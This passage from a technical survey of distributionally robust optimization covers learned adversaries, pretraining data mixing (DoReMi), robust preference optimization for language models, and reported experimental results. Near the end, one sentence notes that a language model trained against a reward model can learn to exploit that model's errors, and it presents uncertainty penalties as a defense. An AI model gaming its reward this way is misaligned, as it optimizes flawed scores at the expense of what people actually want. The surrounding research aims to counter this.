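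CVaR fails the condition for another reason: its conjugate, (s)₊/α, has a kink at zero. Jin and colleagues replace it with the smooth curve

$$\frac1\alpha\log\big(1-\alpha+\alpha e^{s}\big),$$

which approaches CVaR as λ goes to zero. Plain SGD then needs 1/ε⁴ gradients too. The bound also grows as 1/α³, a factor of 125,000 at the α = 0.02 of their experiments, so it does not promise fast training at small α.

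They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to estimate ages from photographs of faces and to classify small images from unbalanced classes. With the chi-square penalty, the fixed-length steps converged after 25 passes on the age task, while SGD had not converged after 100. On the unbalanced classes, accuracy in the worst class rose from 44.8% to 49.8%. Smoothing CVaR removed most of the spikes in training and led to a lower CVaR. These networks contain rectified linear units, whose kinks violate the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not guarantee the speed observed here. A lower robust loss also does not always mean a better model, as the recidivism experiment in *DORO* showed.

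Later work simplified the analysis and reduced the number of gradients. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that the objective is well behaved in the cutoff and difficult only in the model's parameters. They update the cutoff first and shorten the model's step when the slope in the cutoff is large. This also takes 1/ε⁴ gradients. A second version takes 1/ε³ because it updates the previous gradient estimate with the difference between gradients at successive parameters, instead of estimating each gradient afresh. In their tests, their algorithms did better than Jin and colleagues'. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) handles a fixed radius instead of a penalty, for chi-square and other Cressie–Read balls. The amount of computation per step does not depend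 on the size of the dataset.

### Running estimates for the KL divergence

With a KL penalty, the robust loss is λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], and the logarithm makes batch estimates of it biased. For two equally likely examples with losses 0 and 5 and λ = 1, the robust loss is 4.31, but batches of one example give estimates of 0 or 5, which average 2.5.

Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reduce the bias by carrying an estimate of E[exp(ℓ/λ)] from step to step, so it draws on many earlier batches. A second running estimate tracks the gradient of this average, and dividing the second by the first gives the step direction. To update the estimates, the algorithm evaluates each new example at both the old and the new parameters, which roughly doubles the computation per example. In return, it stores no weights for individual examples,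 while a primal-dual method must store all n. It needs about 1/ε³ samples for smooth losses, including non-convex ones. On a dataset of about 265,000 images, the researchers report training more than twice as fast as with competing methods, which saved days.

The guarantee requires the loss to have an upper bound, and its constants can grow exponentially with that bound divided by λ. If the bound is 10 and λ = 1, the logarithm's slope can reach about 22,000. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) extends the approach to a KL ball with a fixed radius, for convex and non-convex losses.

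Fidon and colleagues use the same divergence, but they store the most recent loss ℓ of every training example and draw batches with probabilities proportional to exp(βℓ), where β plays the role of 1/λ. High-loss examples appear more often, and the network trains on each batch in the usual way. The method needs one stored number per example and one pass over those numbers per step. The stored losses are out of date for examples that have not appeared recently, so an optional correction reweights the batch after computing its new losses. In brain tumor segmentation, the method slightly reduced the variation in quality between scans.

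Some training data are confidential. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, add noise to the gradients so that the trained model reveals little about any single record. For bounded losses, the size of the remaining gradient is of order (√d/(nε))^(2/3), where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples, and ε here measures how much the model may reveal about a record. With a million examples, a million parameters and ε = 1, this is about 0.01 before constants and logarithmic factors.

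### Optimizers for deep learning

Most of these algorithms update the model with some form of SGD, while people who train neural networks usually prefer Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) name this mismatch as one reason DRO is rarely used in deep learning. They also object to computing the adversary's exact weights at every step, as the KL formula does. Early in training, a high loss may only mean that the network has not yet learned much. With λ = 0.1, two equally large groups with losses of 2 and 1.5 would immediately differ in weight by a factor of about 150.

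Their optimizer, ALSO, changes the weights gradually. The user sorts the data into groups, which may be classes, data sources or single examples. At each step, the optimizer draws an ordinary batch from the whole dataset, multiplies each example's gradient by the weight of its group and passes the result to Adam. It then raises the weights of groups with high loss, while a KL penalty pulls all the weights back toward a chosen starting distribution. The model update and the weight update both extrapolate from the last two gradients, which helps to prevent overshooting as the model and the weights respond to each other. The optimizer needs extra memory for one weight per group and a copy of the previous gradient.

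Feoktistov and colleagues prove that their method converges for smooth non-convex losses and noisy gradients. They report that it outperforms ordinary optimizers and earlier DRO methods on tasks including unbalanced data, tabular data and adversarial attacks. When the groups are broad, it solves a penalized form of the group objective.

### Solving Wasserstein problems by sampling

With a Wasserstein ball, training on batches of examples causes no bias as long as the penalty λ is fixed, because the dual formula is then a plain average over examples. The worst point near each example is hard to find, and gradient ascent can miss it. Sinkhorn sets replace this search with a soft maximum, an average over nearby points that can be estimated by sampling.

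Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, turn this into a general solver. For each training example zᵢ, the algorithm draws S random points zⱼ from a normal distribution around it and gives them weights proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(z_j)-\lambda c(z_i,z_j)}{s}\Big),$$

where s sets the amount of smoothing. The weighted average of the gradients at these points gives the direction for the decision. The difference between the radius and the weighted average transport cost gives the direction for λ, which rises if the points have moved too far.

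The method is for decisions with complicated constraints, such as routing traffic through a road network. Projecting a decision back onto the allowed set can be very slow, so Villuendas and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Each step solves a simpler problem with a linear objective over that set and moves part of the way toward its solution. They prove that for smooth convex losses and bounded sets, the smoothed objective is convex, λ can stay within a known range and the gradient noise is bounded, the conditions a standard convergence proof needs. In traffic and spanning-tree problems, solutions from ordinary optimization performed worse on new data than predicted, while the robust solutions performed better than predicted.

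Sampling becomes less practical in high dimensions. In a spanning-tree problem with 50 vertices and 350 edges, 100 training examples with ten random points each require about 122 million numbers per step, so Villuendas and colleagues process a few examples at a time. Random points also rarely lie in the worst direction. For a 784-pixel image, if the loss is nearly linear around it, a random change typically alters the loss by about 1/28 as much as the worst change of the same length. The method therefore suits problems with few uncertain quantities better than it suits images.

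### Software

Levy and colleagues published PyTorch code for their batch and multilevel estimators. The code works with any model that PyTorch can differentiate, although their convergence proofs cover only convex losses. In most training scripts, using the batch estimator requires replacing only the line that averages the losses. Feoktistov and colleagues have released code for ALSO. For smaller problems, the *DRO* library covers more kinds of uncertainty sets.

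## Learned adversaries (from 2020)

For the uncertainty sets described so far, a formula gives the adversary's best response to the current losses. From 2020, researchers trained a second model to act as the adversary. The uncertainty set then contains only the distributions that this model can represent, so the model's architecture determines which examples gain weight together. For instance, a small network that takes a user's age and region as input can't raise the weight of one user without raising the weights of similar users. This restriction can limit the over-pessimism of unrestricted balls without requiring predefined groups.

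### A network that weights the examples

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, wanted to protect groups defined by race and sex without using either attribute in training. Their method, *adversarially reweighted learning*, solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \frac1n\sum_i \lambda_i\,\ell_i,\qquad \lambda_i=1+\frac{n\,f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

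The adversary f_φ is a network that turns an input and its label into a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by the sum of these outputs prevents the adversary from increasing the loss by scaling up every weight, and the added 1 keeps every example in training. The weights λᵢ average 2, so half of the total weight follows the training distribution and the adversary controls the other half.

In the earlier two-group example, suppose the adversary knows only which group each person belongs to. It can raise the minority's share from 10% to 55% by putting its half of the weight on that group. Model A then errs on 24.3% of the reweighted data and model B on 12.8%, so B is the robust choice. If the adversary could instead pick out individual errors, A would err on 54.3% and B on 55.3%, and A would again be the better choice. The objective is the same in both cases, and only the functions available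 to the adversary differ.

Lahoti and colleagues call a group *computationally identifiable* if some function in the adversary's family equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. A linear adversary worked best on their small datasets, and they warn that a more flexible one may fit outliers. They compared the method with ordinary training and with the chi-square method of Hashimoto and colleagues, but not with CVaR. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Each cell gives the AUC overall, in the worst group and in the smallest group:

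| Task | Ordinary training | Chi-square, tuned for overall AUC | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.898 / 0.867 / 0.875 | 0.899 / 0.869 / 0.933 | 0.907 / 0.881 / 0.942 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.813 / 0.790 / 0.824 | 0.709 / 0.683 / 0.729 | 0.823 / 0.798 / 0.832 |
| Recidivism (COMPAS) | 0.748 / 0.674 / 0.774 | 0.699 / 0.616 / 0.704 | 0.743 / 0.658 / 0.785 |

Part of the gain on the Adult dataset seems to come from correcting class imbalance. Only 23% of the people have a high income, and the adversary gave all of them high weights, including those the model classified correctly. An adversary that received race and sex but not the label raised the smallest group's AUC to 0.879, while one that also received the label raised it to 0.907.

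On COMPAS, the worst group did slightly worse than under ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels and the difficulty of identifying the groups in that dataset. A linear model predicted race from the other features and the label with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, 90% on Adult and 94% on the bar exam data. The two higher figures are hard to interpret, because always guessing the largest group can also score well when most people belong to it.

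### A generative model under a KL limit

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used a generative model as the adversary. It is a language model Q_ψ that assigns a probability to every pair of text and label, and the learner solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q_\psi\|P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_\psi}[\ell].$$

Training both players directly on the expected loss failed even on a toy problem with two domains, one 50 times as common as the other. The classifier ended at chance without the KL limit. Adding the limit gave an average accuracy of 58.4% in the worse domain, but the standard deviation between runs was 9.3 points.

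Michel and colleagues therefore changed how each player learns. The classifier never trains on generated text, which might be nonsense. It trains on real examples with weights Q_ψ(x, y)/Q₀(x, y), where Q₀ is the generative model fitted to the training data before the game starts. For the adversary, a fixed price λ replaces the radius. The best unrestricted weights are then proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), as in the KL dual formula, and the generative model learns to imitate them by minimizing

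$$-\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\log Q_\psi(x,y)\big],\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

The adversary is trained like an ordinary language model, but with extra weight on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. A running average over recent batches estimates the normalizing constant Z. The objective minimizes a KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from the derivation, which Michel and colleagues call a rather crude approximation. It still raised accuracy in the worse toy domain to 64.3%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary training, and cut the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

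In most experiments λ was 0.01, so an example whose loss is 0.1 higher gets a target weight about 22,000 times as large. A generative model that matched these targets would put nearly all its probability on a few examples. The model's slow learning seems to be the main thing that prevents this. Changing λ by a factor of ten in either direction hardly affected the best worst-group accuracy, whereas a tenfold increase in the adversary's learning rate lowered it from 50% to 39%.

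### Likelihood ratios without a generative model

Computing exact probabilities is expensive for text, and the image models that the researchers tried were far too slow. Their next method, in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022), drops the generative model. A network f_ψ, usually similar in design to the classifier, gives each example a score, and the scores in a batch determine the weights:

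$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ \sum_i r_i\,\ell_i-\lambda\sum_i r_i\log r_i,\qquad r_i=\frac{e^{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}}.$$

The second sum is the KL penalty. Normalizing within the batch avoids a pass through the whole dataset at every step, but it makes an example's weight depend on the other examples in its batch. With one example per batch, the method reduces to ordinary training. Batches of 16 or more worked well.

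The researchers tested both adversaries on sentiment classification of film reviews. They put "so," in front of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, so the word became a misleading sign of a negative review. The other text task was to detect abusive tweets, with groups defined by label and estimated dialect. The likelihood-ratio version also ran on the waterbird and CelebA photographs. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent:

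| Training | Reviews | Tweets | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 / 95.1 | 19.6 / 81.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 40.3 / 95.9 |
| CVaR | 24.4 / 89.0 | 11.2 / 69.2 | 44.7 / 71.9 | 36.0 / 94.6 |
| KL ball | 28.1 / 92.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 | 72.2 / 90.5 | 43.3 / 95.7 |
| Generative adversary | 35.0 / 84.2 | 30.3 / 79.9 | – | – |
| Likelihood-ratio adversary | 50.7 / 86.6 | 53.5 / 76.6 | 73.5 / 90.2 | 55.8 / 93.1 |
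| Group objective, known groups | 67.7 / 77.9 | 55.2 / 72.4 | 85.6 / 89.1 | 89.2 / 92.6 |

The likelihood-ratio adversary nearly matched the group objective on tweets without using group labels. It helped much less on photographs. Its lead over the KL ball on Waterbirds was within the variation between runs, and on CelebA it was 33 points behind training with known groups.

On the review data, the learned weights were a more reliable guide to the misleading word than the losses were. Positive reviews that start with "so," made up 26% of the tenth of validation examples with the highest learned weights, compared with 9% of the tenth with the highest losses. The learned adversary was also less sensitive to wrong labels. When Michel and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training labels with random ones, average accuracy fell by about 5 points with the learned adversary and by about 20 with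 CVaR, chi-square and KL balls.

### Stronger adversaries and worse models

If f_ψ could give every example its own score, the best weights would again be proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), and the method would reduce to DRO with a plain KL ball. Large networks can come close to this, so the architecture alone does not explain the results. Michel and colleagues suspected that updating the classifier and adversary at the same time keeps the adversary from reaching that solution. They tested this on a toy problem by letting the adversary take several steps for each classifier step. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of adversary steps grew, and fell more for larger adversaries.

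With 100 adversary steps per classifier step, training did not converge even when both models were linear. In the linear case, the game is convex for the classifier and concave for the adversary, so any point where both stop moving is a true solution. Simultaneous updates consistently found a solution. Taking many adversary steps probably prevents convergence because the adversary moves nearly all the weight to whichever domain is currently worse, and the classifier then overcorrects. However, no theorem guarantees that simultaneous updates converge for neural networks.

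The protection that training provides depends on learning rates and step counts as well as on the uncertainty set in the formula. In the dual formula, any choice of the multipliers gives an upper bound on the robust loss, but the loss against a trained adversary is only a lower bound on the worst case over its set. A model can therefore look robust because a weak adversary missed something worse.

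A low loss against the model's own adversary is therefore poor evidence. The accuracies above are more convincing because they come from groups that the adversary never received. On the review data, a smaller generative model predicted the text far less well but produced a better classifier, with 43.7% accuracy in the worst group instead of 35.0%. Michel and colleagues credit the weighting of real examples, which makes the quality of the generated text less important. But without group labels, it would have been hard to tell which classifier was better. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for applications without demographic data.

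### Choosing when to stop

The rule for choosing the final model matters as much as the adversary. On the review data, Michel and colleagues saved a classifier after each pass through the training data and compared rules for choosing one. Choosing the classifier with the highest average validation accuracy gave 0% accuracy in the worst group, while choosing by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, gave 51%.

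They solve this by reusing the adversaries from earlier in training. The *minmax* rule scores each saved classifier by its highest reweighted validation loss against any saved adversary and keeps the classifier with the lowest score. This gave 25%. Discarding adversaries whose estimated KL divergence exceeded log 10 raised the result to 31%, and a version that saves storage by keeping only the best classifier so far did equally well. A limit of log 10 is just wide enough to let an adversary put all its weight on a tenth of the data. The positive reviews with "so," make up only 2.5%, so an adversary within the limit can't put all its weight on them, but it can raise their share to about 77%.

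The remaining gap of about 19 points shows how much it helps to have validation data that reflect the shift. On the tweet task, choosing models with validation groups raised worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1% for ordinary training, from 17.5% to 43.1% for the KL ball and from 30.3% to 47.6% for the generative adversary. The generative adversary's lead over the KL ball shrank from 13 points to less than 5, so part of the apparent benefit of a better uncertainty set comes from better model selection. The likelihood-ratio adversary's 53.5% is harder to explain this way, because it was achieved without validation groups and still exceeds all three results obtained with them.

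### Adversaries that create new examples

Reweighting real data cannot cover a shift to new inputs. A generative adversary can supply such inputs, but something must then keep them plausible.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the Wasserstein ball and use a neural network to search it. With a finite dataset, the usual worst case moves probability between a limited number of points. In some detection problems, the optimal detector is then defined only on the training points, and computing it takes a linear program with about n² variables, or 25 million for 5,000 images. Their method, FlowDRO, learns a continuous, invertible map T that maximizes the average of

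$$\ell(T(x))-\lambda\,\|T(x)-x\|^2.$$

A sequence of network blocks, trained one after another, moves the data gradually. Because the same map moves every input, similar inputs tend to move in similar ways, and the map also applies to inputs outside the training data. Xu and colleagues argue that this can be more stable than training a generative adversarial network, since it needs no second network to evaluate the output. Their argument applies to finding the worst distribution for a fixed classifier. If the classifier is also being trained, there are again two models trained against each other.

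Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draw the worst examples by simulation instead of learning a map. They do this for the Sinkhorn sets described earlier. Starting from a training example zᵢ, each step is

$$z\ \leftarrow\ z+\eta\,\nabla\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^2\big]+\sqrt{2\eta s}\;\xi,$$

where ξ is random normal noise and s sets the amount of smoothing. Without noise, this is the gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues. With it, the points can leave a poor local maximum. A refinement also copies points in high-scoring regions and removes others.

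Xu and Zhu fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against deliberately altered images. At the middle of three attack strengths, the error was 55.4% after ordinary training, 47.8% with noiseless ascent, 21.8% with noise and 20.6% with the refinement. But the refined method raised the error on unaltered photographs from 6.4% to 11.1%. With poor settings, the sampler also produces unrealistic images if it runs too long. The proposed remedy is to use points from earlier in the simulation, but someone still has to decide which images are realistic.

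Two methods from 2026 use a generative model for that judgment. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) starts from a model trained to generate data like the training set. The uncertainty set contains the output distribution of every version of this model whose reconstruction loss on the training data is below a limit. Wen and Yang prove that limiting the loss also limits KL(P‖Q), up to terms that do not depend on the adversary's parameters. Unlike KL(Q‖P), this divergence can be finite when Q includes new inputs.

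The KL limit barely constrains what those inputs look like. If Q is an equal mixture of the training distribution and any other distribution, even pure noise, KL(P‖Q) is at most log 2, or about 0.69. Keeping the new examples realistic therefore depends on the generative model's architecture and earlier training.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) combines a generator with a transport limit. The method makes one decision robust at a time, such as today's order or a robot's route, and needs only samples from a forecasting model. The adversary is a second generator that maximizes the expected loss while its samples stay within a fixed Sinkhorn divergence of the forecaster's samples for the same situation. A multiplier enforces this limit by rising when the adversary exceeds it and falling otherwise.

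In the main test, a robot had to cross a scene with pedestrians, and a pretrained model predicted their paths. Across 200 tasks, the robot collided in 22 when it took the predictions as given, in 14 with a KL ball, in 34 with a Wasserstein ball around the sampled paths and in 11 with the generator. The Wasserstein adversary could change each path into one that no pedestrian would follow, and the robot reached its goal in only 142 tasks with it, compared with 195 with the generator. The 200 tasks came from only 50 scenes, so the difference between 14 and 11 collisions is weak evidence that the generator is safer than the KL ball.

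The method's advantage was smaller on real sales data. In a newsvendor problem with 20 retail products, it lowered the average cost by 2.2% compared with using the forecasts directly, and by 0.8% compared with a Wasserstein ball. Wen and Yang's set, as Zhang and colleagues implemented it, led to orders about a third larger and costs 39% higher than using the forecasts directly.

The convergence proof assumes that the adversary finds its best response at every step, which gradient ascent on a neural network does not guarantee. Even if that assumption holds, the bound includes an error term that more training does not remove. The choice of generator also limits the protection. If no setting of its parameters can produce a pedestrian who stops suddenly, a larger radius will not add one to the uncertainty set.

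## Robust objectives in language model training (from 2023)

Since 2023, researchers have added an adversary to both main stages of language model training. In pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, the adversary changes the proportions of the text sources. In preference training, where the model learns to give the kinds of responses that people prefer, the adversary may change the mix of prompts or annotators, the preference labels, or the reward for a response.

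### Setting the mix of pretraining text

The Pile, a public dataset, combines 22 sources such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Its creators chose the proportion of each source by judgment. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used the group objective to choose the proportions instead.

They first train a small *reference model* in the ordinary way on the default mix. They then train a *proxy model* of the same size against an adversary that sets a weight q_g for each source g:

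$$\min_\theta\ \max_q\ \sum_g q_g\,\big(\ell_g(\theta)-\ell_g^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The *excess loss* is the proxy model's loss minus the reference model's loss. After each batch, the adversary multiplies each source's weight by the exponential of its excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two sources have equal weights and excess losses of 0.5 and 0.1, their new weights are about 60% and 40%. Finally, Xie and colleagues average the weights over the whole run, discard both small models and train the large model in the ordinary way on text drawn in proportion to the averaged weights.

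The reference loss, like the baseline that Oren and colleagues subtracted, keeps the adversary from favoring text that no model can predict well. The excess loss is also small for very easy text, because the proxy soon learns it. When Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's loss instead of the excess loss, the large model improved less.

Keeping the weights and discarding the proxy has a theoretical justification in convex problems. If the loss under the worst mixture has a single minimum, ordinary training on that mixture produces the robust model. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, where the two training methods can produce quite different models. A proxy with 1 billion parameters predicted all 22 sources worse than an ordinary model of the same size, but a new model trained on data mixed according to the proxy's averaged weights predicted 19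 of them better than the ordinary model did.

The main experiment used proxies with 280 million parameters to set the data mix for a model with 8 billion, which added 8% to the compute needed to train the large model. The share of the largest web source rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary model, whose accuracy it matched in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from every source better than the ordinary model did, including sources whose share had fallen.

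The proxy with 1 billion parameters favored a different web source and produced a worse 8-billion-parameter model than the smaller proxy did. On a second dataset with just eight sources, the first round of the method did only about as well as equal shares. A second round, with a new reference model trained on the first round's weights, matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, but they do not report using the method for a released model.

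### Later comparisons of data mixes

*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) reports that its method produces a model that predicts text better than one trained with DoReMi's weights. The method adjusts the data mix during a single training run, favoring the sources with the highest current loss, so it needs no reference model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the model trained with DoReMi's weights scored 27.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so the test could hardly separate the methods.

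A more damaging comparison appears in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), which includes two versions of DoReMi and the data mix of OLMo, an open language model. The table gives the losses at the largest training budget, where lower is better:

| Test | DoReMi, proportional | DoReMi, uniform | OLMo mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 1.48 | 1.96 | 1.40 |
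| Translation (Flores) | 2.54 | 6.02 | 2.55 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 1.47 | 2.42 | 1.18 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 1.20 | 3.74 | 1.02 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.45 |

The better DoReMi mix does worse than OLMo's on four of the five tests and about the same on translation. The names of the two versions match the starting mixes that Xie and colleagues suggest, either proportional to source size or uniform. If the names do refer to those starting mixes, the result depends heavily on a choice the user makes before the adversary adjusts the weights.

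DoReMi's uncertainty set contains mixtures of the pretraining sources, and a model that predicts all of these sources fairly well may not be good at mathematics or programming. Newer methods often optimize directly for chosen tasks. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025), for example, trains small models on many different mixes and uses their scores to predict which mix will work best. It and *GEM* (2026) still use DoReMi as a baseline.

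### Balls around preference data

*Preference optimization* trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, each with a label for the preferred one. A *reward model* is a separate network that learns from such pairs to score single responses, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The standard form of preference optimization, known as DPO, uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) with the margin

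$$m=b\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right),$$

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred response, π gives the model's probabilities, π_ref gives those of the model before preference training, and b is a constant. The margin measures how much training has moved the model toward y₁ and away from y₂.

The robust methods described below come from university groups, whose experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. None of the papers reports that a leading laboratory uses its method, though some may.

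The broadest set lets the adversary change the prompts, the responses and the rewards together. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) builds on a method called REBEL. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. REBEL then updates the model so that the difference between the two responses' log-probability changes, divided by a step size, matches the difference between their rewards. The loss is the squared gap between the two.

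The robust version replaces the average squared error with its worst case over a ball of distributions. For a Wasserstein ball, Sahu and Wells approximate this worst case by adding a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the data. For a KL ball, they weight each pair in the batch exponentially in its loss. For a chi-square ball, they search for the cutoff in the dual formula. Their printed formula has the factor √(2ε), but their definition of the divergence requires √(1 + ε). For ε below one half, the printed expression falls without limit as the cutoff decreases, so the results labeled chi-square may not come from an exact chi-square ball.

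One test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a reward that combined scores for anger and fear. The models were trained with a weight of 10% on anger and tested with weights from 0% to 100%. Ordinary methods lost reward as the weight moved away from 10%, while the chi-square version stayed the most stable. The theory does not fully explain this result, because changing the weight on anger changes the rewards of the same responses. Reweighting recorded examples cannot do that, so the shift lies outside the KL and chi-square balls.

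In another test, the researchers trained Llama models on one collection of prompts and tested them on human preferences from a different dataset. They counted how often training had moved the model toward the response people preferred. For the model with 8 billion parameters, this share was 75.0% with REBEL, 76.9% with the Wasserstein version, 77.3% with KL and 78.0% with chi-square, with reported uncertainties of 1.1 to 1.4 points. The researchers did not construct the shift between datasets to fit their uncertainty sets, which makes the gain more convincing. But the test used existing responses, so it doesn't show whether the model writes better ones.

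### Uncertain preference labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that guarding against an adversary that controls the prompts, responses and labels wastes protection on unlikely prompts and responses. Developers choose the prompts and generate the responses, but human judgments stay noisy no matter how many they collect. The method therefore lets the adversary change only the labels, which record those judgments.

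Let q be the estimated probability that people prefer the first response, from several votes or a reward model's scores. For each pair, the adversary may choose any probability p with (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q), a chi-square ball with ρ equal to twice the radius in the scaling used here. It moves p against the model's current preference. Unless p reaches 0 or 1, the robust loss is the ordinary expected loss plus

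$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

This formula adds almost no computation to training, and it penalizes strong preferences where people's judgments are divided. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can make both responses equally likely to win whenever q is between about 35% and 65%. The best margin for such a pair is zero, so the model learns no preference from it.

If q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears. Many datasets contain only one yes-or-no label per pair. Unless the user softens these labels first, the method is identical to ordinary preference optimization and gives no protection against a wrong label.

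Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, which has nearly 4 billion parameters, and mixed reversed preferences into the label probabilities. They compared their method with DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier method with a KL set. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above the preferred response in the dataset:

| Training | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
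|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| Robust labels, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| Robust labels, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper claims that its method leads at every noise level on this measure, but both competitors did better with 30% of labels flipped. The lead at 60% is also less impressive than it looks, because the method may have won by learning the least from reversed labels. At that rate, a response that everyone prefers is labeled as preferred only 40% of the time, so the data favor the worse response. All label probabilities then lie between 40% and 60%, and the method with ρ = 0.1 learns no preference in that range.

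In a second task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote reward functions for a program that allocates health workers' phone calls. With unaltered labels, DPO had a win rate of 55.0% and the robust method 35.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell to 45.0% and the robust method's rose to 63.9%. Label noise should not improve a method this much, so random variation probably accounts for part of the increase.

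*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also treats the preference probabilities as uncertain, but does not assume that a single score explains them, so people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model plays against a competitor that also writes responses, and the adversary can change the probabilities of all pairs for a prompt within one shared KL budget. Apart from penalties that keep both players near the original model, the robust objective is a lower bound on the win rate for every set of preferences within the budget. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the algorithm penalizes the divergence instead of enforcing the budget. Judges based on other language models preferred the robust model to the non-robust one in five of six summarization settings. Ahmed and colleagues say that their experiments do not verify the guarantee.

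### Difficult parts of a response

A long solution to a mathematics problem may go wrong at one step, so *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) lets the adversary reweight segments of responses. It builds on a method that rewards each token (a word or part of a word) rather than only the complete response. It splits responses where the model gave the chosen token a probability below 5%, with at least 16 tokens per segment and at most eight segments per response.

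The adversary then chooses weights for the segments in a batch from a KL or chi-square set, based on each segment's average loss. The KL version uses exponential weights. The chi-square version minimizes the mean segment loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as in variance regularization. At the start of each update, tokens that did worse than expected have high losses, so both versions put more emphasis on discouraging bad segments.

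They trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems. The accuracies were:

| Test | Token rewards only | With chi-square set | With KL set |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| The same test in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

The researchers used standard tests that were not designed around the uncertainty set. But the largest gain came on school mathematics, the test closest to the training data, and gains were much smaller when the language changed. When the researchers trained on the school mathematics problems themselves, neither robust version improved on the ordinary one. Each result comes from one training run, and the 4.4-point gain on competition mathematics amounts to 22 of 500 problems.

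Cutting responses into segments seemed to help. The chi-square version scored 18.6% on competition mathematics when it weighted whole responses instead. In programming, Jin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The robust versions raised accuracy on one test from 60.6% to 69.0% and 70.2%, but ordinary training on example solutions reached 69.4%. The robust methods took 16% to 17% longer to train than the method they extend.

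### Uncertain rewards

A language model trained against a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. One defense is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL adversary to derive how much to lower it.

For a given prompt and response, let p be a distribution over possible rewards r, for instance the scores of several reward models. The adversary chooses another distribution Q and pays β for each unit of KL divergence. By the same calculation as for the KL dual formula, the robust reward is

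$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

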